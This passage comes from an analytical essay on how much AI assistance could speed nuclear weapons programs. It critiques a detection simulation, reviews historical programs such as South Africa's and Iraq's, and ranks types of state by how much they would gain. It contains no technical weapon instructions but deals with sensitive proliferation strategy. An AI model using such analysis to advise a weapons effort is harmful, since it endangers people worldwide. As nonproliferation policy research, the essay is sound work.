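Allison and Herzog print the detection formula in two incompatible forms. In their first version, and again in an appendix, the sign in the exponent is reversed, so detection becomes more likely as hiding gets easier. Taken as printed, the first version would give about 0.32 undetected attempts in the slow case and 0.05 in the fastest, making the slow case the most dangerous. The later version, given above, has the correct sign and gives about 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40 from the slow case to the fastest, close to the published results. The error therefore seems to be in the printed formulas rather than in the main calculations.

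A second mistake affects their policy advice. They say that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, it would reduce the share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 percent, a cut of about 6 percent. Halving the risk would require a floor of about 55 percent. The claim also contradicts their appendix, where lowering the floor from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by only about a quarter.

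The opportunity scenario also has smaller problems. Allison and Herzog say that the attempt rate doubles when P is about 45 points ahead, but under their formula it doubles at 33. Their printed settings also give about 0.42 and 1.34 undetected attempts in the two faster cases, instead of the published 0.36 and 1.44. Doubling the setting for how steeply the attempt rate rises reproduces the published figures. These corrections don't change the order of the three cases, but the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

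### What happens after a program escapes detection

Allison and Herzog describe undetected attempts as "successful", but a program can stay hidden and still fail. Only three of the ten weapons projects that Hymans dates to 1970 or later had produced a bomb by 2012. If three in ten undetected attempts succeeded, the 0.40 attempts in the fastest case would produce 0.12 bombs, and the 1.44 would produce about 0.43. This adjustment is rough because AI might raise the success rate, and because other countries discovered and attacked some of the failed projects, such as Syria's.

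The simulation leaves out management and absorptive capacity. P is the same for every state, so Libya in the 1990s would get the same P as a country with experienced engineers and honest managers. Better AI raises P whether or not anyone uses it well. If a program's main obstacle is a minister who punishes people for reporting bad news, P could rise for years without bringing the program closer to a bomb.

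The simulation also gives each attempt only one chance of detection, while a real program has to stay hidden for years. If outsiders had a 10 percent chance of finding a program each year, about 35 percent of programs would remain hidden after ten years (0.9¹⁰). Bad management that slows a program would therefore also give outsiders more time to find it.

Some omissions make the simulation too optimistic. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though other governments knew about its program, so fewer undetected attempts would not necessarily mean fewer new nuclear states.

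D also follows a fixed timetable, no matter how fast P grows. If Montgomery is right, a sudden increase in P would prompt governments to improve detection sooner, but if Allison and Herzog are right about bureaucratic delay, the improvements might come later than years 3 and 7.

### The authors' caveats and later work

Allison and Herzog (2025) call the simulation "a conceptual framework, not a forecast" on the website for its interactive version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*. In the article, they acknowledge that the attempt rate leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, and that one state's decision to seek a bomb can influence another's. They suggest that future researchers combine the simulation with models of how states respond to each other.

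The article won a best paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis and the journal's editors, according to CNS (2025), the nonproliferation research center where Herzog works. Nobody appears to have published a detailed check of the article's equations. Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and the Bomb* (2026), the announcement of a March 2026 panel discussion, still presented it as an open question whether new technologies would make a bomb easier to build.

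A January 2026 study by Bajema and Zarka addresses some of the same questions as the simulation, though it was not written in response. Experts at their workshop thought that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics could help overcome gaps in tacit knowledge, shorten a program's timeline, shrink its facilities and help it avoid detection. This supports the assumption that P will rise. But Bajema and Zarka judge that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons program, which suggests a much slower rise than in the fastest case. They recommend that researchers establish what current AI models can do in weapons-relevant work and measure uplift regularly. Evidence from these measurements could replace some of the assumptions about P's growth, but it would not show how well a particular state could use AI's help.

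## Which programs would gain most

The table below applies the counterfactual test to eight programs. It splits Iraq's program at 1987, when Hussein Kamel took over, and adds South Africa's, which built six nuclear weapons with a small staff before the government dismantled them.

| Program | Binding constraint | Could AI ease it? | Next constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | Producing plutonium | A little, by solving plant problems sooner | Experiments and engineering for the bomb |
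| Britain, 1947–1952 | Fissile material, and skilled staff whom other departments would not release | A little | Production techniques that workers had to practice |
| Livermore, 1952–1955 | Experience in judging new designs | Partly | No test results for untried designs |
| Libya, 1970–2003 | People who could use the equipment | Yes, if a small team could work undisturbed | Material and parts from abroad |
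| Iraq, 1981–1987 | Unreliable enrichment trials | Yes | Managers who hid delays |
| Iraq, 1987–1991 | Coercive management | Hardly | Too little time before the war |
| South Africa, 1974–1989 | Enriched uranium, then testing and approval of the weapons | Partly | The government's own limit on the arsenal |
| United States (Fogbank), 2000–2008 | An undocumented feature of an old process | Partly | Time to practice in the new plant |
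| Iran since June 2025 | Probably access to its enriched uranium | No | Lost weapons experience and fear of informants |

Only Libya and pre-1987 Iraq would clearly have gained from AI assistance, and both would soon have met an obstacle that AI could not remove. Some of the other entries are open to dispute. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about Kamel, Iraq after 1987 mainly needed a few more years, and AI might have saved some of that time. If Iran can reach its uranium, it mainly lacks experienced people, and AI could partly make up for that.

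### South Africa's small program

Horton (1999), in *Out of (South) Africa*, estimates that South Africa's program employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, with no more than 300 at any one time. Iraq's program employed an estimated 27,000 and built no weapons. The comparison makes South Africa's program look smaller than it was, because its weapons factory alone had a peak staff of 300, so Horton's figure seems to leave out the people who ran the enrichment plant. Still, only about 20 people were building the weapons in the early 1980s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

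Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, estimated that the weapons program cost 680 million rand. Horton converts this to $500 million, though at the 1994 exchange rate it was about $200 million. Other estimates reach 7 billion rand, apparently because they count much more of the atomic energy budget.

South Africa's program took between five and sixteen years, depending on which start and end dates one uses, so Hymans's figure of about five is at the short end. The government approved research on nuclear explosives for civilian uses in 1971 and their development in 1974. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* also cites an American intelligence report that dates a formal weapons program to 1973. The first device with enriched uranium followed in November 1979, but it was suitable only for a test. Armscor,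 the state arms company, then took over and finished a deliverable weapon in 1982 and the first one that met its own standards in August 1987.

South Africa did much of this work itself, but it had help training its people. FFI describes the program as having little or no foreign assistance, while Horton reports that more than ninety South African scientists and technicians had trained at American nuclear sites. When sanctions cut off such training in the 1970s, the country already had a core of experienced staff.

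South Africa's program was well run compared with Libya's or Iraq's, but those programs set a low standard. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020), the former inspector who called Iraq's program a spectacular failure, describes engineers, physicists, policymakers and soldiers who often worked at cross purposes, and argues that the weapons came too late to be of much use. The Institute for Science and International Security praises the program's patience and competence, but also reports that the atomic energy scientists grew discouraged after Armscor took over, and that some left.

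### What AI could have added in South Africa

AI would have sped up the first weapon more by helping the enrichment plant than by helping with design. Engineers had finished a device without its uranium by mid-1977, more than two years before the plant had produced enough material, so a faster design would probably not have brought the weapon forward. The plant's staff went through years of trial and error, and they had the running equipment, adequate funding and ability to judge suggestions that AI troubleshooting requires. Saving a year of that work could have produced the weapon a year sooner.

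The plant also had a serious accident in August 1979, when an unwanted chemical reaction stopped production. According to Stumpf (1995), the plant did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. The process was South Africa's own, so the operators could not have learned of the danger from another plant's records. A model might have identified the danger from general chemistry, but only if somebody had asked the right question beforehand.

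It is less clear what limited the program after 1981. Stumpf says Armscor completed less than one weapon a year, in step with the supply of uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security puts more weight on strict safety and reliability standards, and on secrecy, which forced a small staff to make many parts itself. AI could have helped plan the tests and diagnose failures. With good models, the staff might not have needed to grow from 100 to 300, which would have left fewer people who could reveal the secret.

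But the government was in no great hurry. In 1985 it confirmed a limit of seven weapons, which it meant to use as a political signal and never in battle. Its strategy had three steps, beginning with silence and ending with a public announcement or an underground test, and it never went beyond the first. With AI, the country might have reached its limit a few years earlier. Nothing suggests it would then have wanted more, and its reasons for giving the weapons up in 1989 would have been the same.

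### A chain of ten tasks

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which one failure can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product requires many tasks, and its expected value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. A firm therefore cannot make up for poor quality by hiring more workers, such as by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

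A weapons program fits this model fairly well. Suppose a program must succeed at ten tasks and has the same chance, q, of succeeding at each. Its overall chance of success is q¹⁰. If four of the tasks are desk work, such as calculation and planning, and AI halves the chance of failure in each of those, the overall chance becomes ((1 + q)/2)⁴ × q⁶.

| Chance of success at each task | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Overall chance multiplied by |
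|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 11% | 17% | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 43% | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 60% | 66% | 6.6 | 1.1 |

The weakest program triples its chance of success but still almost certainly fails. The fairly competent program gains the most in absolute terms, because improving one task raises the overall chance more when the other tasks are likely to succeed. For example, a gain of ten percentage points on one task raises the overall chance by about 3.9 points if the other nine tasks each have a 90 percent chance of success, but by only 0.1 points if they each have a 60 percent chance. The best program gains less than the fairly competent one because it had less to improve.

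The six other tasks also limit the gain. Even if AI made all four desk tasks certain to succeed, the 60 percent program would have only a 4.7 percent chance of success overall. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to AI and reach a similar conclusion about ordinary jobs. They argue that AI's effect depends on where the bottlenecks are, and that the average share of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to it.

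They also describe a benefit that the table leaves out. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and may do them better. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer handles routine cases and can concentrate on difficult diagnoses. If this extra attention cut the chance of failure in the other six tasks by a quarter, the 90 percent program's chance of success would rise from 43 percent to 51 percent, and the 60 percent program's from 1.9 percent to 4.8 percent. But a physicist freed from calculations cannot simply run a machine shop, so a weapons program would probably gain less from this than a hospital.

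Two other studies suggest that the gain from having AI do four desk tasks depends on which four they are. According to *Workflows and Automation*, people often get better at one task by doing related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a group may add little to output. A designer who no longer does calculations, for example, may become worse at noticing a strange test result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the arrangement of tasks matters as well as the share that AI can do. Four desk tasks in a row are probably easier to give to a model than four scattered among workshop jobs, where people would have to describe the results of each job to it.

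### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation follows Kremer in assuming that tasks fail independently. But in a program like Kamel's, one frightening manager can damage every task. In the extreme case, all ten tasks succeed or fail together, so a program with a 60 percent chance at each task would also have a 60 percent chance overall. Better desk work would not raise that chance, because whenever the desk work failed, the other tasks would have failed too.

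The calculation also assumes that AI helps every program equally. The weaker business owners in Kenya did worse with an AI adviser, and weak programs may also use good advice poorly. If AI cut failures in the weakest program's desk tasks by only a tenth, that program's chance of success would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 percent, and most of its large proportional gain would disappear.

The most important assumption is that a failed task ends the program. In practice engineers try again, as they did after Livermore's fizzles and Obeidi's cracked rotor. Suppose that each attempt takes a year and that the program does its tasks in sequence, repeating each one until it succeeds. A task with a 60 percent chance of success then takes an average of 1/0.6 years, or about 20 months. The 60 percent program needs 16.7 years without AI and 15 with it, while the 90 percent program needs 11.1 and 10.9. Under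 these assumptions the weak program gains most in absolute terms as well, saving 20 months compared with fewer than three.

Real programs fall somewhere between these two cases. They can usually repeat a calculation or remake an ordinary part, but they usually can't recover from a mistake that ruins material they spent years producing. In one version of Kremer's model, tasks are done in sequence and a late mistake destroys more valuable work, so firms give the late stages to their best people. A weapons program would have the same reason to do this, and much of its late work is physical. Long programs also run a greater risk of air raids, coups or a change of policy, so a weak program that saves 20 months may still not last the remaining 15 years.

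### Ten years of work, three of them at a desk

The time AI could save is also limited by how much of a program is desk work. If desk work makes up 30 percent of a ten-year program and AI does it five times faster, those three years shrink to about seven months, and the whole program takes 7.6 years. Even if the desk work were instant, the program would still take seven years.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that desk work takes up 30 percent of a program's time, and nobody has published such a figure for a real weapons program. The share probably varies a lot. A slow program is likely to have spent its extra years on broken equipment, missing parts and reorganizations rather than on more calculation. If a 20-year program has the same three years of desk work as a 10-year program, AI saves 2.4 years in each, which is 12 percent of the longer program and 24 percent of the shorter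 one.

The calculation also assumes that desk work and physical work never overlap or affect each other. They overlapped in South Africa before 1979, so faster desk work there might have saved no time. But an AI model that helps with troubleshooting could save more than 2.4 years in a program whose plant has problems.

### The Vienna Center's expert study

In a year-long study published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka asked specialists where AI would help. They began with the literature and interviews, then sent out a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents answered the sections that matched their expertise and could skip questions or add comments. Experts from government, universities and industry then met at a workshop to discuss the results and imagine how the next five to ten years might go.

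The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study expected AI to improve simulations, manufacturing and maintenance in nuclear weapons programs, but not to make the weapons accessible to states that lack the material, plants and skills. Capable states would gain most, partly because they can build their own AI tools, which takes computing power, specialists and carefully prepared data, much of it secret.

In an appendix, however, Bajema and Zarka expect AI to have a potentially greater effect on countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than on established powers, which have already refined their designs. This is consistent with the previous finding if the main beneficiaries are capable newcomers. Likewise, in the ten-task calculation, the fairly competent program gains more than the excellent one.

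The study has several limits besides its small number of nuclear respondents. Bajema and Zarka favored experts who advise or support governments because they considered much of the published literature speculative. These experts know the subject well but may share official assumptions. Most came from the United States and allied countries, so few are likely to have seen from the inside how an isolated or hostile state manages its engineers.

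The study is also partly out of date. The Vienna Center announced it in January 2026, but the experts must have answered the survey before September 2025. Their emphasis on custom tools is the most outdated part, because a general model of late 2026 can do much of what once required a specially trained system, and an open-weight model gives a less wealthy state much of that ability. The need for secret data and for people who can check the answers has changed less.

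### Five types of state

The list below ranks five types of state by how much AI would help them get a first weapon or, if they already have weapons, improve their program. It assumes that they all have good AI models and want to use them.

Competent programs that are short of specialists would gain most. They have fissile material or a plant that works, managers who accept bad news, and engineers who can test a suggestion. AI can partly fill their main shortage, because a good engineer with a model can cover some of a missing colleague's field. Iraq before 1987 came close to this type. Iran would too if it could recover its uranium and its scientists still trusted one another, though a model could not replace the unpublished results that its dead experts remembered.

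Latent states come a close second. They have strong industries, universities and institutions that can run long projects, so they resemble the 95 percent program. They would probably succeed without AI, and they can recruit specialists from civilian work, so AI would add less to their chances of success. It could still save time or let them manage with a smaller secret team. A state without a plant that can produce fissile material would still have to build one, which would limit how much time AI could save.

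Established nuclear powers would gain the third most. They have the best conditions for using AI, with decades of records, many experts and regular experiments. But they already have weapons, and the slow parts of their work are mostly construction, production and testing. As with Fogbank, AI could save them a year or tens of millions of dollars on some problems without changing what they can do. North Korea may gain more than the other established powers, because it has had working plants and test results for much less time and probably has fewer experienced people.

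Rich states with weak institutions rank fourth. They can buy any computer, and coaching might help them use equipment that would otherwise sit idle. But Bajema and Zarka point out that experts in AI and experts in nuclear engineering rarely work in the same team, and a state whose agencies compete or hide information will find it hard to bring them together. This type has the widest range of outcomes. If a ruler protects a group of engineers and lets them work without interference, his program can move up the list, just as Iraq's moved down when Kamel took over.

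Poor, isolated states would gain least. They can download the same open-weight models as other states, but they have few engineers to use them and little money for equipment, and sanctions make every purchase harder. North Korea was such a state, and it took about 29 years to get the bomb. AI could still help such states more than this ranking suggests. For example, it now helps North Korea's remote workers earn foreign currency from work that requires no industrial plant.

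The gap between the top two types is small. If a failed task only causes delay, weak programs save more months than strong ones, which would favor the last two types. They still rank low because they start so far from success, and because bad management would probably waste some of the months saved.

### If machines did the manual work

The ranking could change completely if robots and automated factories took over the hands-on tasks. The ten-task calculation assumed that AI makes each program somewhat better at what it already does, but a machine that does a task by itself does it equally well whoever owns it. For example, machines might do eight of the ten tasks, each with a 95 percent chance of success, leaving the state to manage only obtaining nuclear material and running the organization.

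The program with a 60 percent chance at each task then goes from a 0.6 percent chance of overall success to 24 percent, and the 80 percent program goes from 11 to 42 percent. Both gain more than the 90 percent program, which goes from 35 to 54 percent, while the 95 percent program gains nothing. The weakest program is still the least likely to succeed. Automation could also ease the management problem, because fewer workers would be exposed to intimidation and sensors would record faults that a frightened technician might hide.

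Bajema and Zarka accept that capable robots could change their conclusions. For the next few years, though, their experts expected robots and 3D printing to bring only incremental advantages, mostly for non-nuclear parts, and were skeptical about the most specialized components. Some also thought automation would require new know-how, since somebody has to install the machines, adjust them and notice when they drift.

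That would slow weak states down, as Libya's unopened boxes suggest. Unlike a downloaded model, advanced robots are also physical goods that exporters can refuse to sell and investigators can trace. The first states to benefit would probably be latent ones that make such machines, followed by rich states that can buy them. Poor, isolated states would have to wait until the machines became cheap and common. The ranking is therefore more reliable for the next few years than for a program that starts now and runs for twenty.

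### Who would want a bomb

A state that would gain a lot from AI may not want to use it for weapons. Bajema and Zarka criticize much of the writing on AI and weapons of mass destruction for examining what states could do while neglecting what they intend. Most latent states have had the industry needed to build nuclear weapons for decades and have chosen not to, often because they would risk losing allies, trade and treaties.

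Whether a state tries to build a bomb can therefore matter more than how much AI would help it. In the first version of the ten-task calculation, AI adds 6.6 percentage points to the 95 percent program's chance of success and 1.3 points to the 60 percent program's. If the stronger program belongs to a latent state with only a 2 percent chance of trying, AI adds 0.13 points to the chance that the state gets a bomb. For a weak state that is certain to try, AI adds the full 1.3 points, ten times as much. The latent state would be the greater concern only if its chance of trying were above about 20 percent.

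Governments' intentions also change faster than their industries. South Africa moved from developing nuclear explosives for civilian use to building a deterrent within a few years, as its government came to feel threatened and isolated. It gave up its weapons when Cuban troops began to leave Angola and a new president wanted to end that isolation. AI might tempt a government that had rejected a bomb as too difficult, but a government that gave up the bomb for the sake of its alliances would still have that reason, however good its AI models became.
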